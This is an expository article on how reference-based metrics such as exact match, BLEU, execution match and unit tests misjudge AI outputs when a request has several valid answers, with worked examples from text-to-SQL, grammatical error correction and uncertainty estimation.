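# Evaluating AI outputs when a request has more than one correct answer

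## Requests with several correct answers and the metrics that score them

Developers measure an AI system by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and counting how many of its outputs are correct. Checking every output by hand is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks include a reference for each task, such as an answer, a database query, a translation or a set of program tests, and a script checks the output against it. This works well when a task has one correct answer, but many requests in ordinary language have several. People leave out details that seem obvious to them, ask for an example when many would do, or use vague words like "important". The script can then count a correct output as an error because it differs from the reference.

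Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, contrasts generating free-form text with filtering spam. A spam filter can only choose between "spam" and "not spam", and once people agree on each email's label, any two evaluators will compute the same accuracy. A request for an explanation has a huge number of possible outputs, and good ones differ in wording, order and detail, so a stored response is a useful example of a correct output but rarely the only one.

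### Why correct outputs differ

Sometimes two outputs differ only in wording, as when one system answers a question about the capital of Wisconsin with "Madison" and another with "The capital is Madison". The question is fine, but the comparison should count strings with the same meaning as one answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in its formal definition of an answer, and it treats two database queries as the same output when both return the requested information. The case is less clear-cut when answers describe one fact at different levels of detail, as Rome, Italy and Europe do for the question "Where is the Colosseum?" (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*).

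A clear question can also have many correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how language models express uncertainty, uses the request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." A camel and a scorpion are both correct answers. The person asking has left out nothing they care about, so a clarifying question would only waste their time. The evaluator needs a list of acceptable animals, or a way to check that the named animal lives in the desert.

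A question can also have several correct answers because it is ambiguous. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state, and the person asking almost certainly wants only one of them. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Lee and colleagues propose treating a question as ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both hold under a single interpretation. For ambiguous questions, it does help to rewrite the question, let the system ask which meaning is intended, or store an answer for each interpretation.

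Finally, a criterion can have one meaning but no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the example of "tall". Everyone knows the word refers to height, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, so clarifying the word's meaning doesn't settle borderline cases. An evaluator can set an arbitrary cutoff, or can collect many people's judgments and accept that borderline cases have more than one defensible rating. Some words have several meanings and also lack a sharp boundary. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and after someone picks emotional harm, it is still unclear which cases are bad enough to count.

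Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) define ambiguity and vagueness in rating instructions in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. An instruction is ambiguous if it contains too little information to identify a unique interpretation, and vague if it does not make clear where to draw the line. Either can produce what they call task indeterminacy, where some items in an evaluation have more than one correct response. In their example, raters decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues consider it generally unworkable to delete all such items, because systems have to make judgments about safety and harm, which many people regard as inherently subjective.

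Researchers disagree about which of these questions are ambiguous. Tang and colleagues formally define a question as ambiguous whenever it has more than one correct answer, which includes the question about a desert animal. Lee and colleagues would call that question unambiguous because all its answers are compatible. Their distinction seems more useful for choosing a remedy, because a system that treats any variation in answers as ambiguity will respond to the Colosseum question by asking whether the user means the city or the country. The difference also appears in existing data. Lee and colleagues found 206 questions in AmbigNQ, a dataset of questions with ambiguity labels, that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous although their answers are compatible. One is about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and its answers are a peak, a state and a country.

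An *underspecified request* leaves out information needed to determine a single correct output. The term covers open questions, ambiguous requests and vague criteria, but not mere differences in wording. A *reading* is one reasonable interpretation of a request.

### Valid set, reference and grader

The *valid set* of a request contains all outputs that a competent, informed person would accept for the request as written. Guerdan and colleagues use nearly the same definition, in which a response is valid if it is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. The Cheesehead item therefore has the valid set {Yes, No}.

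The valid set depends on the request and the facts, not on what a particular system has learned. A model that has learned only about the 2016 Jungle Book film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, but "Sterling Holloway" is still correct. Tang and colleagues found that larger models tend to produce more of the valid answers to a question, but even the strongest model they compared fell well short of the full number on average. An evaluator therefore cannot treat a model's own outputs as the valid set.

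A *reference* is a stored answer, query, patch or text with which someone compares outputs. Many authors call it the "gold" answer or label. A *grader* is whatever decides that an output is correct, which may be a matching rule, a test suite, a person or another model. (A person or model in this role is a *judge*.) When a grader rejects a correct output, that is a *false negative*, and when it accepts an incorrect one, a *false positive*. Guerdan and colleagues write the usual score and the desired one as two probabilities:

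- usual score = P(output = reference)
- true performance = P(output is in the valid set)

The two agree when the reference is the only member of the valid set.

Researchers disagree about which responses to an ambiguous request belong in the valid set. Guerdan and colleagues accept a direct answer based on any reasonable reading. The dataset in *Why Don't You Know?* includes 539 questions from which a model and human annotators removed context until no reading was more defensible than another. On these questions, the grader marks a request for clarification as correct and any direct answer as wrong. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, object to models that silently commit to one reading, and train models to list the readings with an answer for each. The right convention probably depends on whether anyone is available to clarify the request and on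 how evenly people divide between the readings. Most of the metrics below can only score a direct answer.

### How common metrics decide that an output is correct

Exact match is the strictest rule. A script normalises the output and the reference, usually by lowercasing them and removing articles and punctuation, then checks whether the two strings are identical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a standard metric for questions whose answer is a passage in a given text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a dataset of over 100,000 such questions on Wikipedia articles. They noted that answers of this form are easier to evaluate than free text, and they collected at least two further answers from other people for each development and test question. They also labelled 192 examples by hand and classed 6.1% as questions where they disagreed with the stored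 answer or where no unique answer existed, such as "What is the main goal of criminal punishment?"

Word overlap gives partial credit. The simplest version, token-level F1, ignores word order and computes

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the output + words in the reference).

If the reference is "Madison", the output "The capital is Madison" fails exact match. After the script removes "The", the output has three words, one of which is in the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If there are several references, the script compares the output with each one and keeps the highest score.

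Longer texts need more elaborate metrics. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed one for machine translation that is still common. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in human reference translations. Each word counts at most as many times as it appears in any one reference, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat". The metric then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the outputs are shorter than the references. *ROUGE* (2004) applies a similar idea to summaries, counting the word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones. Both metrics score how close an output is to the references instead of marking it right or wrong, and people read that score as a measure of quality.

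Execution match is the usual rule for scoring systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It compares the results of queries, so a query can be correct even if it is worded differently from the reference query. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), which introduced the BIRD benchmark, counts a query as correct when its results are identical to those of the reference query. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes the current procedure, which is to run both queries on the same database, turn each result into an unordered set of rows, and check that the sets are equal.

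*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) describes several weaknesses of the rule. Two queries can return equal results on one database without being equivalent, and no algorithm can decide equivalence in general. For the question "What is the first name of the oldest person?", one query might return everyone of the maximum age, while another sorts by age and returns the top row. They agree unless two people share the highest age. The comparison can also hide an ambiguity in the request. Sets contain no duplicates, so a query that returns every age in a table matches one that returns each distinct age once, whichever the user wanted. An alternative, which the paper calls semantic match, rewrites both queries into a normal form and compares those, but it produces false negatives when the rewriting rules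 miss a valid equivalence.

For programs, evaluators mostly use unit tests, small scripts that run the code and check its behaviour. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for these tests in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their main argument was that comparing a program with a reference solution cannot account for the many other programs that do the same thing. They also computed BLEU scores for their model's programs and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

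SWE-bench applies the method to real software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code change human developers made to resolve it. Some tests fail before that change and pass after it, while others pass both before and after and check that nothing else broke. The system receives the report and the code but not the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

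Hidden tests can depend on details of the human solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that calls the function something else fails. This is an *overspecified test*, one that requires a detail the request never stated or implied. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for such tests automatically and flags a task when some reasonable correct fix would fail. In an analysis of a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI distinguishes overly strict tests, which enforce particular implementation details, from underspecified prompts, which omit whole requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.

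### The assumption behind these metrics

All these metrics use the reference to stand for every correct output, but they differ in how much they assume. Exact match requires nearly the same string. Execution match and unit tests accept any rewording, which is a large improvement, but a stored query still fixes one reading of the question, and a test suite may fix one design. Renggli and colleagues give the example "List the names of all the people", which could call for first names, for first and last names in separate columns, or for both joined into one. A benchmark with a single stored query accepts only one of these readings, and the system usually isn't told which. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) argues more broadly that scoring structured outputs against a single reference penalises correct alternatives.

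Papineni and colleagues, who designed BLEU, wrote that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations and that even a human translator would not necessarily get full marks. In their example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily on longer word sequences if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". They argued that BLEU treats all systems alike and uses references from translators with different styles, so the effect cancels out when systems are compared over a whole corpus. That argument is reasonable as long as each system's correct outputs differ from the references about equally often. If one system shares the habits of whoever wrote the references, its advantage does not cancel out, and the resulting errors can be large enough to change a ranking.

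### Reference agreement and self-agreement

*Reference agreement* is how closely an output matches the reference, by any of the rules above. *Self-agreement* is how often a system gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, and measuring it requires no reference. The word "consistency" can refer to either. In *Rethinking Structured Generation* it means agreement across several random outputs for the same input. *Why Don't You Know?* describes "consistency-based" methods that sample several responses and treat their agreement as a sign of confidence.

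Self-agreement across runs does not measure correctness. A system that names Sydney as the capital of Australia on every run has perfect self-agreement but is always wrong, while a system that is asked for a desert animal and answers with a camel, then a scorpion, then a fennec fox has low self-agreement even though every answer is correct.

### An example: the top five customers

A manager types a request into a company's data assistant: "List our top five customers last year." "Top" may refer to revenue or to the number of orders. "Last year" may be the calendar year or the company's financial year. Suppose that competent analysts who cannot ask the manager choose between the four readings with these probabilities:

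| Reading | Ranked by | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | revenue | calendar year | 0.5 |
| B | revenue | financial year | 0.2 |
| C | number of orders | calendar year | 0.2 |
| D | number of orders | financial year | 0.1 |

The probabilities are made up for illustration. Suppose also that each reading leads to a different list of customers, so the valid set contains four lists.

This request is ambiguous by the test of Lee and colleagues, because no single reading makes two of the lists correct. Answers can also differ in wording, since many SQL queries return list A, and execution match treats those queries as equal. The request is not vague, because "five" sets a sharp cut-off, whereas "List our major customers" would be vague because no amount of revenue marks where a customer becomes major.

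The four lists are all valid but not equally common, so their probabilities matter. Seven analysts in ten would rank by revenue, and one in ten would count orders over the financial year. *Coverage* is the probability that the stored references include a valid output sampled in proportion to how often people would produce it. It depends on which readings the benchmark's author stored and how often people choose them.

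## How one reference turns correct outputs into errors

In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) calculated how far a system's score falls when the references include only some of the valid answers. They studied systems that correct learners' English, where one faulty sentence can have hundreds of acceptable corrections, but the calculation applies to any task scored against references.

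### The size of the bias

Here true accuracy is the probability of a valid output, and measured accuracy is the share of outputs that match a reference. Assume for now that every reference is itself valid. An output can then match only if it is correct, so the expected measured accuracy is

P(output is valid) × P(output matches a reference, given that it is valid).

The bias is true accuracy minus this quantity:

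bias = P(valid) × (1 − P(match, given valid)).

Choshen and Abend then consider an idealised system that, whenever it is correct, varies its outputs in the same proportions as people do. For such a system, the probability that a valid output matches is simply the coverage of the references, which gives

- measured accuracy = true accuracy × coverage
- bias = true accuracy × (1 − coverage)

If a system has a true accuracy of 0.9 and the references cover 60% of its correct outputs, it will score 0.54 on average. The 0.36 difference between its accuracy and its score consists entirely of false negatives, which are correct outputs marked as errors.

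The formula does not include the number of test items, so a larger benchmark has the same bias. A score of 0.54 has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 items and half a point with 10,000, but the score is wrong in both cases. Storing more references per item does reduce the bias.

If only some items are underspecified, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share. Suppose 30% of items have a coverage of 0.6 and the rest have a coverage of 1. The same system then loses 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 11 points instead of 36.

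The bias also grows with true accuracy. A system that is never correct loses nothing, because it has no correct outputs for the grader to reject. At a coverage of 0.6, systems with true accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.30 and 0.54, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Their order stays the same only because these idealised systems are assumed to have the same chance of matching the reference when they are correct, which may not be true of real systems.

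### The top five customers with one reference

In the example of the data assistant, a manager asked for "our top five customers last year", and analysts chose between four readings with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the benchmark's author asks one randomly chosen analyst to write the reference query. Suppose also that a system picks readings in the same proportions as the analysts and then carries out its choice without mistakes. Its output matches the reference when both happen to pick the same reading, which has probability

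0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34.

Every list this system produces is correct, and the grader rejects about two in three.

A system that always uses reading A (revenue over the calendar year) matches half the time, because half the analysts would write that reference. Its lists are no more correct than the first system's. No way of choosing readings can have an expected score above 0.50, because that score is always a weighted average of the four probabilities, the largest of which is 0.50. A developer can therefore maximize the expected score by having the system always pick the most popular reading.

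In an actual benchmark, the author draws the reference once and keeps it. If the reference is A, a system that always answers A scores 1, and a system that always answers C (the number of orders over the calendar year) scores 0.

| System | True accuracy | Expected score if a random analyst writes the reference | Score if the stored reference is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies as analysts do | 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
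| Always reading A | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Always reading C | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

If a different analyst wrote the reference for each of many ambiguous requests, these all-or-nothing results would average out to the values in the third column. They would not if one group wrote all the references and always made the same kind of choice the same way.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, found such habits in BIRD and in Spider, another collection of database questions. One choice they examined is what to return when several rows tie for the highest or lowest value. Where the question leaves this open, the references written specifically for BIRD and Spider return a single row more than 90% of the time. For the questions Spider took from two older datasets, about geography and restaurants, the references return a single row in only 21 of 247 cases. A model that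 always returns one row will mostly be marked right on the first group and wrong on the second, even when the wording is the same.

### How a ranking reverses

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, 30 are ambiguous and have reading A as their only reference. System X gives a valid answer on 90% of the clear items and 90% of the ambiguous ones, but it always uses reading C for the ambiguous ones. System Y gives a valid answer on 80% of each group and uses reading A for the ambiguous items.

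| | Clear items (70) | Ambiguous items (30) | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 63 match | 0 match, 27 valid | 63 | 90 |
| System Y | 56 match | 24 match, 24 valid | 80 | 80 |

X is ten points better than Y but appears 17 points worse. The ranking can reverse even when fewer than 30% of the items are ambiguous. X's measured score is 90% of the share of clear items, so it falls below Y's 80% once clear items make up less than 8/9 of the total, as they do when 12 items in a hundred are ambiguous.

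The example is extreme because X never uses the reading in the reference. Real systems are less uniform, but their valid answers can still often differ from the reference. Xu and colleagues gave four current models from Anthropic and OpenAI 79 BIRD questions that two of the researchers had confirmed have two valid readings. By BIRD's rule, 236 of the answers were wrong, but 99 of those were correct under the other reading. Accepting both readings raised accuracy from 25% to 57%. These questions are not typical of BIRD, since Xu and colleagues looked for ones where the choice of reading changes the result. They counted 156 candidates in BIRD's development set, about one question in ten.

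It is sometimes hard to tell whether an item is ambiguous or its reference is wrong. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference counts joined rows and returns 2,260, whereas counting each account once returns 55. Xu and colleagues treat these as two readings, but many people would say 55 is the only correct answer because the question is about the number of accounts. The formula above assumes valid references, so it doesn't cover cases where the reference is wrong.

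*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rescored 19 text-to-SQL systems on 500 BIRD questions with a metric of the same name. A language model first judges whether a query answers the question, using the question and the database but not the reference query. A second step then uses the reference query as evidence against that verdict and can overturn it. GPT-5, with no special training for the task, scored 55.7 by execution match and 88.9 by ROSE. CSC-SQL-32B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, scored 71.5 and 78.3, so its lead of about 16 points under execution match became a deficit of about 11 under ROSE.

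Pei and colleagues think most of the fine-tuned systems learned BIRD's conventions from its training questions, which would make their correct queries match the references more often. That fits system Y above. But wrong references account for roughly 45% of the cases where the two metrics disagree, and ambiguous questions for only about 10%. ROSE agrees well with experts. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.80, compared with 0.26 for execution match. However, Pei and colleagues measured this on 585 outputs for which two experts had reached the same verdict, so the test probably contains too few questions on which reasonable people differ.

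Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, that correcting faulty BIRD items, including ambiguous questions, moved systems by up to nine places in a ranking of 16. These results make it hard to rely on the BLEU designers' argument that such errors cancel out when systems are compared.

### How many corrections a sentence has

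Much of the early work on this problem was about grammatical error correction, in which a system receives a sentence, usually from a language learner, and returns a corrected version. Choshen and Abend studied how many valid corrections a sentence has and how evenly people's choices are spread across them. They took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from essays by learners of English and collected 50 corrections of each from crowd workers, all native speakers in the United States. They asked the workers to make only necessary corrections and not to improve the style.

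One of the most variable sentences was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." The 50 workers produced 44 different corrections. Some replaced "possibilities" with "risk", "chance" or "likelihood", and others rebuilt the sentence around "It is possible that".

Fifty samples cannot show every correction that people might make, so Choshen and Abend estimated the rest with UnseenEst, an algorithm that geneticists had used to estimate how many variants of a gene exist, including undiscovered ones. The averages per sentence were:

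| Probability that a person produces the variant | Number of variants | Their combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| any | 1,351 | 1 |
| at least 0.1% | 74 | 0.75 |
| at least 1% | 8.7 | 0.58 |
| at least 10% | 1.35 | 0.37 |

A few corrections are common, and the rest form a very long list of rare ones. A quarter of the time, a person writes a correction that fewer than one in a thousand others would write.

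To check whether the rare variants were mistakes by careless workers, Choshen and Abend asked three more people to judge whether corrections from the first experiment were valid. Even the rarest passed 78% of the time, but that leaves a fair number of bad ones. The list for the sentence about relatives, for example, includes the ungrammatical "may have be prone to". The figure of 1,351 is therefore too high as a count of valid corrections, and it is extrapolated from 50 samples. I would put more weight on the shape of the distribution, which doesn't depend on the exact total.

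Choshen and Abend dropped four sentences that almost half the workers had left unchanged. References cover such sentences much better, so dropping them lowered the measured coverage. Using only short sentences had the opposite effect, because a longer sentence with several errors has more valid corrections, as the ways of fixing each error multiply.

They then calculated what a perfect system would score if it drew its corrections from the same distribution as people. Under exact match, its expected accuracy was only about 0.5 even with 20 references per sentence. The field's usual metric is F0.5, which compares individual edits instead of whole sentences. Precision P is the share of the system's edits that are in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's edits that the system made, and

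F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R),

which gives precision more weight than recall. With two references per sentence, the standard number at the time, the perfect system's F0.5 was 0.42.

The same thing happened with text simplification, where a system rewrites a sentence in easier language. From 2,500 simplifications of 47 sentences, Choshen and Abend estimated 2,636 variants per sentence. Variants with a probability of at least 0.1% made up only 42% of the total probability, compared with 75% for corrections.

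### Rescaling by human agreement

If a perfect system can score only 0.42, one response is to treat the score that people achieve as the maximum. Bryant and Ng (2015) had proposed this three years earlier in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* Ten annotators corrected 50 student essays for the study, and all ten gave different corrections for one sentence, which began "To put it in the nutshell". System scores also depended on whose corrections were used as the reference. The top entry in a 2014 competition had an F0.5 of 30.7 (out of 100) against one annotator and 23.7 against another.

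Bryant and Ng scored each annotator against the others. People averaged 45.9 when compared with one other annotator and 72.6 when compared with nine. It seemed unreasonable to them to expect a machine to do better than people, so they divided each system's score by the human score. The top system scored 53.5 against nine annotators, which is 74% of the human score.

In the formula, this means dividing measured accuracy by coverage to recover true accuracy. It works for a system whose correct outputs vary as people's do, but it can fail badly for others. In the example of the top five customers, analysts score 0.34 against one another. Among systems that are always correct, one that always uses reading A would have a rescaled score of 0.50/0.34, or 147% of human performance, and one that always uses reading C would have 59%.

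Choshen and Abend agreed that a human correction deserves full marks, but objected that the references' limited coverage does not lower every system's score by the same factor. Two systems from 2016 had a higher F0.5 than the perfect system Choshen and Abend simulated. Those two systems made few changes and concentrated on errors with few possible corrections, where a valid edit is likely to be in the references. Bryant and Ng's results also suggest that the factor varies. The top system's rescaled score was 61% with one reference and 74% with nine. A common factor would have cancelled out and left the rescaled score unchanged.

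Later systems made the problem more obvious. *Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction with Hybrid Machine Translation* (2018) describes a system that reached nearly 100% of the average human score. It had higher precision than people but lower recall, and the paper notes that such systems may miss obvious errors. In *Grammatical Error Correction*, Qorib and Ng (2022) applied the 2015 procedure to two newer systems, which scored 78.6 and 80.9, or 108% and 111% of the human score of 72.6.

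Ng had co-written the original proposal, but he and Qorib did not conclude that the systems were better than people. One system left "The first place was gotting by us" unchanged. Even with nine references, the two systems scored zero on 9% and 13% of the sentences. Qorib and Ng called for a test set with harder sentences. That would probably lower the scores, but sentences that need more rewriting also tend to have more valid corrections, so the references could cover a smaller share of them.

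### The incentive to leave text unchanged

Choshen and Abend also showed why a system might do well by making few changes. Suppose it suspects that a phrase is wrong. Let p(detect) be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, and p(correct) the probability that the system's best correction is valid. If the system leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit when the phrase was fine after all, with probability 1 − p(detect). If it makes the correction, it gets credit only when the correction is valid and also appears in the references. Leaving the phrase alone therefore pays when

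p(correct) × coverage < 1 − p(detect).

Suppose a phrase has an 80% chance of being wrong (p(detect) = 0.8), a proposed correction has a 60% chance of being valid (p(correct) = 0.6), and a valid correction has a 30% chance of matching the reference (coverage = 0.3). Correcting the phrase earns credit with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while leaving it alone earns credit with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. The writer would much prefer the correction, which raises the chance of a valid phrase from 20% to 60%. If the other two probabilities stay the same, correcting scores higher only when coverage is above one third.

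A metric that favours precision strengthens the incentive to leave errors uncorrected, because a wrong edit then lowers the score more than a missed error does. Choshen and Abend give each credited edit a reward of 1 and each uncredited edit a penalty of α. With α = 0.5, the expected value of correcting falls to 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.82 = −0.23, and coverage would have to reach about 0.78 before correcting was worthwhile.

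Coverage depends heavily on the type of error. A verb that disagrees with its subject (which linguists call a closed-class error) usually has one correction, while a badly chosen word (an open-class error) may have a dozen. In Bryant and Ng's data, people scored almost 90 against nine colleagues on subject–verb agreement and noun number, and much lower on word choice and word order. The incentive to leave errors uncorrected should therefore be strongest for open-class errors.

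The systems of the time did correct less than humans, especially where an error had many valid corrections. Choshen and Abend compared entries in the 2014 competition and three later systems with human corrections of the same essays. The human annotator changed six words in 36 of the sentences, and no system did so in more than five. The 2014 systems made about 96% as many corrections to noun number as the references did, but only 28% as many replacements of nouns and 15% as many replacements of verbs. Punctuation was an exception, since the systems rarely corrected it even though it has few options. In one typical sentence, "This is especially to people who are overseas", the annotators inserted a word, giving "true for people" and "relevant to people". Most systems changed nothing, and none added the missing word.

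The metric may not have caused this caution, because choosing the right word is also harder than fixing a plural. Choshen and Abend tested the metric's effect more directly. For each sentence, they took one system's 100 best candidate corrections and selected the one with the highest score. When they scored the candidates against more references, the selected ones changed more words. So scoring against few references does favour cautious corrections, at least when the system has bolder ones available.

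Language models now often correct a sentence by rewriting all of it. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human preferences between corrections. Scores from ERRANT, a standard tool that compares edits with a reference, matched human preferences in only about 40% of comparisons between a rewriting system and a traditional one. Across twelve systems, ERRANT's scores correlated weakly with human ratings (0.39 on one set of judgments). When two sets of fluent human corrections were added, the correlation fell to −0.58. Two unusual entries can change a correlation a lot when there are only 14, and the correlation between rankings fell less, from 0.36 to −0.13. Even so, a useful metric should not agree less with human ratings when good human corrections are included.

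*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,730 corrections by a fine-tuned GPT-4o that differed from the reference. Two other language models judged each correction, and people settled disagreements. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 36% of cases, rated the two as equally valid in 38%, and preferred the reference in 26%. ERRANT gives no credit for any of these corrections because they differ from the reference, though a version the judges preferred is not necessarily correct.

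Labib and colleagues also report that the model corrected 96% of spelling errors but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns and 48% of wrongly chosen verbs. They conclude that language models struggle with decisions about meaning, which may be true. But they classified the errors with ERRANT's categories, and if they counted a correction only when it matched the reference, they would have marked valid synonyms as failures. Some of the gap between spelling and word choice would then come from valid corrections missing from the reference rather than from the model's mistakes.

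## Scoring a system by how often it agrees with itself

Evaluators measure self-agreement to check whether a system behaves the same way on every run, and to guess which answers are wrong when there is no reference answer. Both uses are less reliable when a request has several correct answers.

### The metrics and their arithmetic

*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two independent answers to the same request match. If a system gives answer i with probability pᵢ, its pairwise agreement is the sum of pᵢ² over all answers. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling, say, ten answers and calculating the share of pairs that match.

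The data assistant that varies among the four readings of "our top five customers last year" has a pairwise agreement of 0.34. This equals its expected score against a randomly chosen analyst's reference, because both are calculated the same way. An assistant that always uses reading A (revenue over the calendar year) has a pairwise agreement of 1.

*Agreement across paraphrases* uses the same calculation, but the two answers come from different wordings of the request. It is meant to test whether irrelevant changes in wording affect the answer, but when a request is ambiguous, a change in wording may be relevant. "Which five customers spent the most with us last year?" suggests revenue, while "Which five customers ordered from us most last year?" suggests the number of orders. A system that answers the first with list A and the second with list C shows no agreement, even though it has probably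 interpreted both correctly.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely answers spread after the evaluator has grouped them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is now the probability of group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With natural logarithms, the assistant whose answers vary across the readings has an entropy of 1.22, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four groups. An assistant that always gives the same list has an entropy of 0. Grouping merges answers that differ only in wording, but Tbilisi and Atlanta stay separate because they answer different readings of the question about Georgia's capital.

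*pass^k* is the probability that a grader accepts all of k attempts. If the grader accepts each independent attempt with probability p, pass^k = p^k. The better-known pass@k is the probability that the grader accepts at least one attempt, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Unlike the other metrics here, pass^k needs a grader, so it reflects correctness as well as repeatability, and the grader's mistakes affect the score.

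The table shows the example with reading A as the only stored reference. The last row shows an assistant that sorts the wrong way and always returns the five customers with the lowest revenue.

| System | True accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Semantic entropy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies as analysts do | 1 | 0.34 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Always reading A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
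| Always reading C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the bottom five | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The varying assistant has a pass@4 of 0.94 and a pass^4 of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A developer seeing those two numbers would conclude that the assistant can do the task but does it unreliably, although every list it produced was correct. The assistant that always uses reading C gets the same scores as the faulty one. The two differ only in true accuracy, which none of these metrics measures.

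Self-agreement is also easy to raise without improving the answers. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and turning off that randomness would push the varying assistant's agreement close to 1 without changing its accuracy. *Position*, a 2026 paper on methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, argues that most of these methods only cluster the model's outputs and so miss answers that are stable but incorrect.

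### Several valid answers make a model look unsure

Using agreement to find errors assumes that a model will repeat an answer it has learned but give different answers when it is guessing. *Why Don't You Know?* tested how well this works when answers also vary for other reasons.

The study started from questions with several known answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one in three ways, and human annotators checked, edited or rejected the results, leaving 539 sets of three. One version has a single correct answer. Another asks for any one of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, such as a question about a language spoken "in that region" that doesn't name the region. All three versions stay on the same subject, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from the subject.

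Five models answered the questions, and 16 methods scored the uncertainty of each answer. Some methods use the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, some use agreement between sampled answers, and some (including semantic entropy) combine the two. One method prompts the model to state the probability that its answer is correct.

The main measure is the *prediction rejection ratio*, or PRR. Suppose an operator withholds the most uncertain answers first and tracks the average accuracy of those that remain. The area under that curve shows how well the uncertainty score sorts good answers from bad ones, and PRR rescales it:

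PRR = (area for the method − area for random order) / (area for the ideal order − area for random order).

A PRR of 0 means that using the score to decide which answers to withhold works no better than choosing at random, and a PRR of 1 means that all the wrong answers are withheld before any correct ones. The study withholds at most 75% of answers, because a system that answers almost nothing is of little use.

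On average over the five models, PRR fell for all 16 methods when questions had several valid answers. For semantic entropy it fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The models' accuracy did not fall in the same way:

| Model | Accuracy, one valid answer | Accuracy, several valid answers | PRR of semantic entropy, one valid answer | PRR of semantic entropy, several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.611 | 0.640 |
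| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.605 | 0.484 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.743 | 0.237 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.454 | 0.252 |

The fall comes from the uncertainty scores, not from false negatives, because the grader in this part of the study accepted any answer on the list. If a model has learned N equally good answers and divides its probability evenly among them, each has probability 1/N, and both the entropy and the negative log-probability of any one answer equal log N. A model that has learned none of the correct answers and divides its probability evenly among N wrong ones gets the same value.

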